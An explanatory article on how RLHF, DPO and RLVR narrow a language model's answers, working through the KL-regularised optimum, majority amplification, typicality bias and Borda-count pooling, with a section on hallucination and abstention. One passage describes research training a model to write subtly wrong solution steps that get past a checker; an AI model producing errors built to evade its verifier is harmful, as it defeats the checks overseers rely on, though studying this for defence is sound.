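# How RLHF narrows a language model's answers, and whether it reduces hallucination

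## What does RLHF change in a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give answers that people rate highly. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. The method helped turn programs that only continue a text into assistants that follow instructions. Critics say that a model trained this way tends to give the same few conventional answers when asked the same open-ended question many times. Some researchers expected RLHF to stop models from making things up, but whether it does is still disputed.

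### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A base model is a language model whose only training has been to predict text in this way. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives a probability for a whole answer y to a prompt x:

π(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

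A base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of "Tell me a joke about coffee", including good jokes, bad jokes, and text that isn't a joke, such as a request for a joke about tea.

Software turns the probabilities into text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random in proportion to its probability, adding it to the text and repeating. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before each draw by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as T approaches 0 the chance of drawing the most likely token approaches 1.

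Sharpening a distribution raises every probability to the same power above 1 and then rescales the results to sum to 1, which shifts probability toward the most likely answers. Suppose a model can tell only four coffee jokes, each a single token, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities, and after rescaling they are about 53, 30, 13 and 3%.

### The training steps

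All training after the base stage is called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version of RLHF, which was used to turn OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT.

They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. About 40 contractors wrote examples of the desired behaviour, and the SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. For the coffee prompt, a contractor would write one joke, and training would make that joke and others like it more probable, and the stray request for a joke about tea less probable.

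Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, can reduce variety before RLHF begins. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten answers to "Tell me a funny joke" from a model after ordinary SFT. Four are the same joke about a chicken going to a séance, and three are the one about scientists not trusting atoms. Ten samples, presented as a contrast to a rival training method, are weak evidence of how common the effect is, but they show that a model can repeat itself without reinforcement learning.

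Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so personal taste could have influenced many of the rankings.

A reward model then learns to give each answer a single score, r, that accounts for these choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

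P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to prefer either answer. If A leads by one point, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over all the pairs. Because only differences between scores matter, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the whole scale so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. Each answer is scored separately, so a coffee joke earns the same reward however many times the model has already told it.

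The last step is the reinforcement learning itself. The model samples an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No person needs to read these answers, and Ouyang and colleagues used a further 31,000 prompts without human labels. Leaving aside an extra term that they sometimes added to preserve the base model's skills, the training maximises

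E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first part is the average reward. In the second, π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference model, here the SFT model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the answers that the model in training produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities move apart. β sets the weight of this penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

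*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, gives two reasons for penalising a model that drifts from the reference model. First, the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those it saw in training. When the researchers let a summarising model drift too far, people liked its summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. Second, the penalty preserves variety by deterring the model from "collapsing to a single mode". *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains how by splitting the penalty into two parts. One rewards answers to which the reference model assigns high probability, which keeps the text fluent. The other rewards answers to which the model in training currently assigns low probability, which discourages repetition. The people who built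 RLHF had seen the danger of narrowing, and with the penalty in place the best attainable policy still produces a range of answers.

Much of the recent evidence comes from two related methods. One, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model, and is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with a check on the answer, such as a software test or a known solution to a mathematics problem. RLVR may also omit the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a model in mathematics and code, describes this penalty as mainly a hindrance.

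### A varied and a narrowed distribution

Narrowing is a loss of variety in a model's answers to the same prompt. Papers also call it mode collapse or diversity collapse, where the mode is the most likely answer. In the earlier example of four invented jokes, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, two people who each ask for a coffee joke will get the same one 30% of the time. If the most likely joke rises to 97% and the others fall to 1% each, they will get the same joke 94% of the time, although the model can still produce all four.

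A language model can give much the same answer each time it is asked a question. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) show five replies to "Tell me a joke about coffee", and all five are the same pun about a coffee that got mugged and went to the police. When they asked for five jokes with a probability attached to each, the list included jokes about a latte in therapy and a cold brew on a gap year. A model asked repeatedly to name a US state answered California 95% of the time. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) reports similar repetition in an early ChatGPT. About 90% of the jokes the researchers collected were repeats of the same 25, and the top four made up more than half.

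Separately, different models can give similar answers. In a blog post, Zhang and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all producing the same coffee joke. The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* describes a larger test, in which a team led by Liwei Jiang had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. The answers fell into two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. RLHF could produce this similarity, but so could shared training data or text copied from other chatbots, and the team did not determine the cause.

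### One claim or five?

RLHF is often said to push a model towards the single least-wrong answer. Luo, King and colleagues make a similar claim in *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, writing that current models "are designed to converge to the single 'correct' or conventional answer". Their paper is about people who need to see many options, such as a student looking for a thesis topic. They attribute the convergence partly to RLHF, which they say favours the majority's choice, but also to leaderboards that reward accuracy and to sampling methods, such as top-k and nucleus sampling, that exclude less likely tokens.

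The researchers' most striking result came from asking GPT-5.1 a thousand times for five interesting battlefields in world history. Ordinary sampling produced 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America. When the researchers inserted random words into the prompt and the answer, the count rose to 1,307. By default, then, users see very little of what the model knows. But both counts come from the same trained model, so we can't tell from the difference what RLHF changed.

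Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, blames preference training more directly. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes "a severe loss" of diversity as a side effect of RLHF and similar methods. According to Branwen, this loss makes temperature useless and correct answers harder to find by repeated sampling. Branwen also acknowledges that the default answer often gets much better, which is why casual users rarely notice the loss.

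*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, did much to make mode collapse known, but its original title wrongly blamed RLHF. The post compared an OpenAI base model, davinci, with a tuned version, text-davinci-002. Asked for a random whole number up to 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while the tuned model strongly preferred 97. On another question, raising the temperature to 1.4 added little variety to the tuned model's answers, and at 1.9 they soon became incoherent. Janus later learned from several sources that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF and added a correction, though the observations still stood. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* examined text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and found that it generally did not show the collapse.

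It is safer, then, to break the summary into five claims and ask for evidence on each.

Most obviously, RLHF makes a language model's outputs less varied. Testing this requires samples from the same model before and after a given training stage, with the same prompts and temperature. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) makes this comparison for random number generation and finds that common post-training recipes make the answers less random than the base model's.

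The Bradley-Terry formula does not guarantee another claimed effect, that the surviving answer is the one raters object to least. If 55% of raters prefer a rude coffee joke to a mild one, the rude joke gets the higher score, however much the other 45% dislike it, because each comparison records only which answer a rater preferred, not how strongly. Bland answers win only if raters tend to choose them, for example because they like familiar text, and showing that they do requires evidence about people.

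Exploration is how many different approaches a model tries on a problem. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model samples, so it cannot reinforce an approach the model never tries. Varied wording does not help if every attempt follows the same faulty method. This concern is greatest under RLVR, and *Magistral* describes changes to the training algorithm made specifically to keep the spread of token probabilities from collapsing.

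The fourth claim concerns calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Confidence can mean the probability that the model assigns to an answer or the level that it states in words, and the two can differ. Low variety is a different fault from poor calibration, because a model can give the same answer every time and still state its confidence fairly. Suppose a claim is 80% likely to be true. A base model sampled many times might answer "yes" in 80% of the samples and "no" in the rest. Most people would rather read "probably" every time, and a model trained to please them may answer that. "Probably" is a fair statement of confidence, but nobody can recover the 80% by counting the model's answers.

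The last claim, which favours RLHF, is that the trained model hallucinates less, meaning that it presents fewer false or unsupported statements as fact. Ouyang and colleagues measured a narrower kind of hallucination, information absent from the text that the model was supposed to summarise or answer from. They found it in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT had been through both SFT and reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the difference.

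A model can also hallucinate less without knowing more if it abstains, either by declining to answer or by admitting that it does not know. When Ouyang and colleagues told their models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF models tended to give true but uninformative replies, and GPT-3 was worse at this. A fair test has to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a model that declined every question would never hallucinate.

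## Why does maximising a reward concentrate a model on one answer?

RLHF maximises the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference model. An exact formula gives the answer probabilities that maximise this quantity. At commonly used values of β, one answer often gets nearly all the probability, even if people only slightly prefer it. A model can therefore lose variety because training succeeded in maximising this quantity.

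### The distribution that maximises the objective

For a single prompt x, the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Moving probability to a high-scoring answer raises the average reward, but it also raises the logarithm, and so the penalty. To find the best balance, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, fold the reward into the logarithm, a derivation that goes back to earlier work. Because r equals β · log(exp(r/β)), the objective becomes

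J(π) = −β · Σ π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)])

The terms in square brackets don't add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing each by their total, Z(x), turns them into a probability distribution, π*:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π = π*. The reference model, the rewards and β therefore completely determine RLHF's target, π*.

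Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B removes Z(x) and leaves the odds between them:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equal probability, and A's reward is 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, the odds of A over B are e to 1, so A gets 73% and B gets 27%. At β = 0.02, the odds are e⁵, or about 148, to 1, and the split is 99.3% to 0.7%. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the odds are e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, to 1.

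The same thing happens to the four invented coffee jokes, which started at 40, 30, 20 and 10%. If the first scores 0.1 more than the others, its share rises to 64% at β = 0.1 and to 99% at β = 0.02. If the fourth joke gets the extra 0.1 instead, its share rises from 10% to 23% at β = 0.1 and to 94% at β = 0.02. The answer that takes over can therefore differ from the one the reference model favoured. The fourth joke overtakes the first once β falls below about 0.07, which is the reward gap divided by the natural logarithm of 4, the ratio of their starting shares.

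The penalty for leaving the reference model can be too small to stop a model from always giving one answer. If that answer is y, the penalty is only β · log(1/π_ref(y)), which is 0.92β for the first joke. Telling only that joke raises the average reward by 0.06. At β = 0.02 the penalty is 0.018, so this scores better than staying with the reference model. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.092, which is more than the gain in reward, and a mixture of jokes scores better.

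Repeating a long answer word for word incurs a much larger penalty, because the reference model gives any exact long text a tiny probability. If each of 100 tokens had a 50% chance, the penalty would be about 69β, or 1.4 points of reward at β = 0.02. But a joke can be worded in thousands of ways, and the probabilities of those wordings add up. If they all get the same reward, the odds formula applies to jokes as it does to single texts, so the model can end up telling one joke almost every time while still varying the wording.

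The formula depends only on the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Values of β from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers' rewards are on the same scale.

### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a share p of raters prefers A to B, a reward model that fits their preferences perfectly will score A higher by log(p / (1 − p)). A reward gap of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a 52.5% to 47.5% split among raters.

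Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, substitute that gap into the optimum. For two competing answers they get

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

where p is now the share of raters who prefer y, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If the reference model has no favourite, the trained model's probabilities are the raters' own split, sharpened with an exponent of 1/β. Suppose 60% prefer A and β is 0.1. The raters' odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model's odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so it gives A 98% of the time.

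Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the model would give the majority's answer if it started out equally likely to give either answer.

| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

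The result extends to more than two answers if a single set of scores can account for all the raters' choices. Each answer's share is then the proportion of people who like it best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20, 15 and 10%. If the model starts out equally likely to give each option and β = 0.1, the optimal model chooses a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

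DPO, which shares this target, rearranges the formula for π* to write the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, as β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a constant. The constant cancels when this expression is put into the Bradley-Terry formula, so training can fit the human comparisons directly. To fit a 60–40 split in human preference between two answers at β = 0.1, the language model has to shift its odds between them by a factor of 58 relative to the reference model.

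Whether this amplification does harm depends on why the raters disagreed. If 60% chose the correct answer and 40% misread the question, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is more accurate than its raters. Slocum and colleagues concede this, reporting that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they used and that much of this is thought to be random error, which a majority vote would filter out. But the model would favour the majority's answer just as strongly if the other 40% had a different sense of humour, and the comparisons alone don't show which case applies.

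One of their examples overstates the effect of a weak preference. They suggest that the optimal model will use one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if raters have no strong preference between them. But a true tie leaves the reference model's odds unchanged, and a 51–49 preference at β = 0.1 produces only a 60–40 split. Near-exclusive use of one synonym requires a stronger preference or a β near the bottom of their range. Small preferences still matter, but how much depends heavily on β, which developers choose.

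### When several answers are equally good

Under RLVR, a checker typically gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. The exponential in the odds formula is therefore 1 for any two correct answers, and their odds stay the same as in the reference model. For example, if the reference model gives three correct solutions probabilities of 40, 30 and 20% and a wrong one 10%, then at β = 0.1 the wrong solution's probability falls to almost zero and the correct ones rise to about 44, 33 and 22%.

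GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that if the reference model is a thousand times more likely to use one correct method than another, the ideal trained model is too, whatever the value of β. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, two of which earned the same reward, the reference model was 15 times more likely to give one of those two than the other, and training left that ratio unchanged.

They count such a target as collapsed because they want every good answer to have a high probability. Under the definition of narrowing as a loss of variety, however, the target loses only wrong answers. Their complaint is that equal rewards do not make a model more varied than its reference, which is weaker than saying that equal rewards make it less varied. The complaint also applies less directly to RLHF, because a reward model gives graded scores and exact ties are unlikely.

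Some researchers have tried to keep variety by replacing the usual penalty, reverse KL, with forward KL. Forward KL averages log(π_ref/π) over answers from the reference model, so it penalises the new model heavily for dropping answers that the reference model often produces. Textbooks therefore describe reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering".

GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from fitting a simple shape, such as a single bell curve, to a distribution with two peaks. The bell curve can't match both peaks, so the choice of divergence decides whether it settles on one or stretches across both. A language model is flexible enough to match either target closely, and what matters is the target itself. With a forward penalty the optimum is

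π(y | x) = β · π_ref(y | x) / (Λ − r(x, y))

where Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they again keep the reference model's odds.

When rewards differ, a forward KL penalty favours the better answer less strongly than a reverse one. If two equally likely answers have a reward gap of 0.1, the better one gets 71% of the probability at β = 0.1 and 91% at β = 0.02, compared with 73% and 99.3% under reverse KL. At β = 0.001, forward KL gives it 99.5%. The weaker answer would still appear about once in 200 samples, whereas reverse KL would in effect eliminate it, but a user who asks a few times would see no difference.

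GX-Chen and colleagues show that, with either penalty, some values of β leave two good answers with substantial probability, so KL-regularised training does not always have a collapsed target, despite the paper's title. They argue that common settings, with a small β and uneven rewards or uneven starting odds, usually do not do so.

### Why training can narrow more than the optimum requires

One of their own experiments produced more narrowing than the formula predicts. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random whole number that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally as long as the format was right. At the optimum, the model would keep its original odds between 1 and 2. But with β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up giving only 1 or only 2. Most settled on 1, which the model already favoured. The runs that settled on 2 depart even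 further from the optimum, where the more likely of two equally rewarded answers stays more likely.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause in the path that training takes. A model in reinforcement learning learns from its own samples, so an answer that it gives 60% of the time receives twice as many updates as one that it gives 30% of the time. They treat each answer as a single choice and follow the average update, without a KL penalty. The log odds between A and B then change at the rate

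p_A · a_A − p_B · a_B

where p is an answer's current probability and a, its advantage, is its reward minus the model's current average reward.

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 60% and 30%, and a wrong answer has the remaining 10%. The average reward is 0.9, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.1. Multiplying each advantage by the answer's probability gives 0.06 and 0.03, so the more likely answer extends its lead even though the two are equally good. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 0.1%, the odds between the correct answers have risen from 2:1 to roughly 10:1.

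Training can even raise the probability of a common answer faster than that of a better but rarer one. If an answer with a reward of 0.9 has a probability of 60%, an answer with a reward of 1.0 has a probability of 10%, and the rest earn nothing, the average reward is 0.64. The two answers beat that average by 0.26 and 0.36, and multiplying these advantages by the answers' probabilities gives 0.156 and 0.036. The better answer has the larger advantage, but its expected update is smaller because the model samples it much less often.

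Sinha and colleagues' proof contains no KL penalty, so it doesn't support their claim that collapse is inevitable even with one. Adding the penalty replaces the reward with r − β · log(π/π_ref). At π* that quantity is the same for every answer, so every advantage is zero and the drift stops. There is also no drift if all the answers earn the same reward from the start, since none is then better than average. The feedback loop therefore occurs only when some answers earn less reward than others and the penalty is absent or weak.

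RLVR often meets both conditions. *Magistral*, for example, dropped the KL penalty. In the test with 1 and 2, the penalty was present but small. A tenfold shift in the odds between the two numbers changes the penalised reward by at most 0.07 at β = 0.03, and by about 0.002 at β = 0.001. A correctly formatted answer earns a full point. Because the penalty does so little to restore the original odds, an accidental imbalance in a few early batches might decide which number the model ends on. That would explain the runs that ended on 2, but this is a conjecture.

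Sinha and colleagues also ran a test on a small grid with two end points that earned the same reward. Thirty-five routes led to one and seven to the other. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each sample's reward with the average of its group, and added a bonus for randomness. The program found both end points early, but by the end nearly every run went to the one with 35 routes. If all 42 routes had stayed equally likely, 83% of runs would have gone there. The closest parallel in language is an idea with many natural phrasings, which starts with an advantage over an idea with only a few.

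Their language-model experiment used a KL penalty and problems with a known, finite list of valid answers. After ordinary GRPO, samples from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model covered 16% of the valid answers on a task about cause and effect, 32% on one about three-dimensional structures and 9.5% on one about logical expressions. Dividing each reward by the answer's frequency in its group raised these figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. This is good evidence that the change increases variety, but weaker evidence for their explanation of why variety fell, because giving rare answers a larger reward could increase variety whatever had reduced it.

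None of this applies to standard DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't sample from the model during training. If a DPO model narrows, the shape of the optimum and the limits of its data are more likely causes.

Training can also stop well short of the optimum the formula describes, so how close a particular model gets has to be measured. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model, a set-up much closer to RLHF than the number test. The average number of distinct answers to a prompt was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after another standard algorithm, differences well within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.193, while variety in word sequences rose.

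### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse?

There is a formal argument that maximising a reward concentrates a model on one answer. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and another to catch them. They worried that the first model would keep making the same mistake, and in an appendix they try to prove that it can't.

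The proof starts from the same formula for π*, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by an exponential. An exponential is always positive, so if the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, π* does too. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution", where the support is the set of answers with a probability above zero.

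The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a probability of exactly zero. A model that gives the majority's joke 98% of the time and the other joke 2% of the time satisfies it, and so does one that gives the other joke once in a million tries. Someone who asks the 98% model for five jokes has about a 10% chance of seeing the other joke. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a model is narrow in the ordinary sense, which depends on what people see when they sample it a handful of times.

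Juneja and colleagues note that the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as the penalty's weight approaches zero. They set the weight at 0.01 and added a bonus for randomness, also weighted at 0.01. The exponent divides the reward by the sum of these weights, so an error certain to get past the checker becomes e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as likely as an equally plausible error certain to be caught. This suits their purpose, since they want deceptive errors, but it does not guarantee variety.

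Without a KL penalty, the optimum would put all its probability on the top-scoring answers, and a larger β always moves the odds back towards the reference model. Slocum and colleagues' opposite claim, that the KL penalty causes the loss of diversity, is therefore also wrong if read literally. Their more precise objection is that β controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the reference model, and they propose setting the two separately.

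A developer who uses a single β therefore has to trade off removing bad answers against keeping a variety of good ones. Suppose the fourth coffee joke is gibberish and scores a full point below the others. At β = 1, the trained model still produces it about 4% of the time, which is far too often for a commercial product. At β = 0.1, the model produces it only about once in 200,000 answers, but a 60–40 split in people's preferences between two good jokes becomes a 98–2 split in its answers.

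## Why do human ratings favour conventional answers?

When β is small, training turns a slight lead in reward into near-certainty, but the formula for the optimum does not determine which answer leads. If RLHF usually settles on conventional answers, something in the human ratings must give those answers higher rewards. Individual raters may prefer familiar text. Pooling the choices of raters who disagree can also favour a compromise, even if none of them prefers familiar text.

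### A preference for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues blame the raters' taste. They cite findings from psychology that people come to like what they have met often, and that they tend to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process. They call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias, and they model it by splitting the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

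Here r_true is how good the answer really is. The answer's log-probability under the base model is a stand-in for how conventional it is, and α sets how strongly raters reward conventionality. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer and cancels out.

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)) / β)

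Because exp((α/β) · log π_ref) equals π_ref raised to the power α/β, the two π_ref terms combine:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, so the training sharpens the reference distribution. When answers are equally good, training raises the reference model's odds between them to the power γ, which favours the more typical ones. Without the bias, those odds would stay the same.

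Suppose the four single-token coffee jokes, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, are equally funny. If α is 0.57, the lower of Zhang and colleagues' two main estimates, and β is 0.1, then γ is 6.7. The first joke's share rises to 87%, while the others fall to 13%, 0.8% and less than 0.01%. The fourth joke can still overtake the first, but only if it is better by more than 0.93 points of reward. Without the bias, a margin of 0.14 would be enough.

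### How good is the evidence for typicality bias?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured each answer's average per-token probability under two base models. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these pairs and found that the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

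They also ran a cruder check with five smaller base models on four preference datasets. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 52 to 62% of pairs. This check did not adjust for correctness, and GPT-4 had chosen the preferred answers in one dataset, so it is weaker evidence about human taste.

The main test measured the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a single-token joke these are the same. For an answer of 100 tokens, the average is the total divided by 100, so the exponent becomes 1 + α/(100β), which is about 1.06 at β = 0.1 instead of 6.7. Zhang and colleagues also describe a limiting case in which γ is so large that the model gives only the most typical answer, but their estimates don't support that for long answers.

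Even so, the bias could have a large effect. If one answer is one standard deviation more typical than another, the odds that raters prefer it are about 1.42 to 1. At β = 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, so the more typical answer's probability relative to the other's becomes about 33 times what it was under the reference model.

Raters may not have been responding to typicality at all. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, more complete or better written, and a base model will often assign the better-written one a higher probability. Matching answers on correctness does not remove the effect of these differences from α. Length could also explain the preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that length systematically distorts human preference judgments. Length can also distort measures of typicality. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026),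 in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that very short stories looked improbable simply because a model has little context at the start of a text. Zhang and colleagues' formula reduces that problem by including the prompt, but it does not correct for any preference raters have for long answers.

The relationship between a text's probability and its rating is also unlikely to be a straight line. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the probability range. Gibberish is improbable, and a sentence repeated over and over can be extremely probable. A positive α may therefore partly reflect raters rejecting bad text at the improbable end, which would be little evidence of how they choose between two well-written jokes. The tie-breaker is supposed to matter most for jokes, although "correctness" hardly applies to them.

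Nik Khah and Bahreini's own experiment tested taste in fiction, using language models rather than people as judges. Checkpoints from two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, compared pairs of short stories, and the researchers estimated how the choice varied with predictability when length was held fixed. An α of 0.57 would mean that, when two stories are about evenly matched, making one more predictable by one unit of log-probability per token raises its chance of winning by about 14 percentage points. The same change raised the chance by 5.7 points with OLMo-2's base model as judge and lowered it by 2.4 points with Zephyr's, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

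Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable, but no trained judge's estimated preference for predictable stories grew by as much as one point. The test used only ten prompts, so a shift of up to about five points on the most different pairs remains possible. The result suggests that a strong preference for predictable text is not universal once length is controlled for, but it doesn't rule out a bias in people, since the judges weren't people. A convincing test would ask people to choose between creative answers that are similar in length and fluency but differ in how conventional they are.

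### How pooling raters favours a compromise

A reward model gives each answer one score, even when the people whose choices it learned from disagree. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", such as the rater's income, sense of humour or reading of the instructions. They prove that, when hidden context affects the choices, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of being preferred to another answer from the same set.

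Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training raises or lowers an answer's score until its predicted average win rate matches its actual one:

Borda(y) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The right-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises. If one answer wins more often on average than another, it must therefore have the higher score.

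Suppose people rank three replies to someone who has asked for feedback on a poem. Reply A is blunt, B is gushing and C is polite and lukewarm. Of the raters, 45% rank them A, C, B, another 45% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 10% rank them C, A, B.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | – | 55% | 45% | 50% | 45% | 45% |
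| B (gushing) | 45% | – | 45% | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| C (lukewarm) | 55% | 55% | – | 55% | 10% | 0% |

C wins although only 10% of people like it best. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these comparisons gives C a score about 0.13 points higher than A's and 0.27 higher than B's. If the reference model assigns the three replies equal probability, the optimal model produces C 75% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.9% of the time at β = 0.02.

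RLHF can choose the "least wrong" answer in the sense that C is the reply people reject least often. The calculation does not depend on whether C is accurate, and if the poem is terrible, the blunt reply may be the true one.

The result is compatible with the survey on income inequality, where the most popular first choice won, because that calculation assumed that a single set of scores could account for all the raters' choices. No single set can do that here. The best fit predicts that C beats A 53% of the time, but the true figure is 55%.

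In the poem example, C also beats each rival head to head, so a simple majority rule would choose it too. But Borda count can override a majority. In the coffee joke example, 55% prefer the rude joke to the mild one, so the rude joke scores higher when those are the only two. Suppose a dull joke is added, and the 55% rank the three rude, mild, dull, while the other 45% rank them mild, dull, rude. The rude joke still beats each of the others 55% of the time, so its Borda count is 55%. The mild joke beats the rude one 45% of the time and the dull one every time, so its Borda count is the average, 72.5%. The mild joke now scores higher, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the first two they prefer.

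The outcome thus depends partly on which answers are in the comparison set. A language model usually writes those answers, and Halpern and colleagues point out that it may produce many near-copies of the same one. In the example, each additional dull joke would widen the mild joke's lead.

How developers process the ratings also matters. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair before training the reward model. The voting rule then ranks answers by how many rivals each one beats by a majority, so the rude joke would win again. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result that RLHF follows the majority on each pair if only one person labels each comparison. The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. In practice, a reward model is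 trained on a small number of comparisons and estimates the rest from similarities between answers, so it may only roughly follow Borda count.

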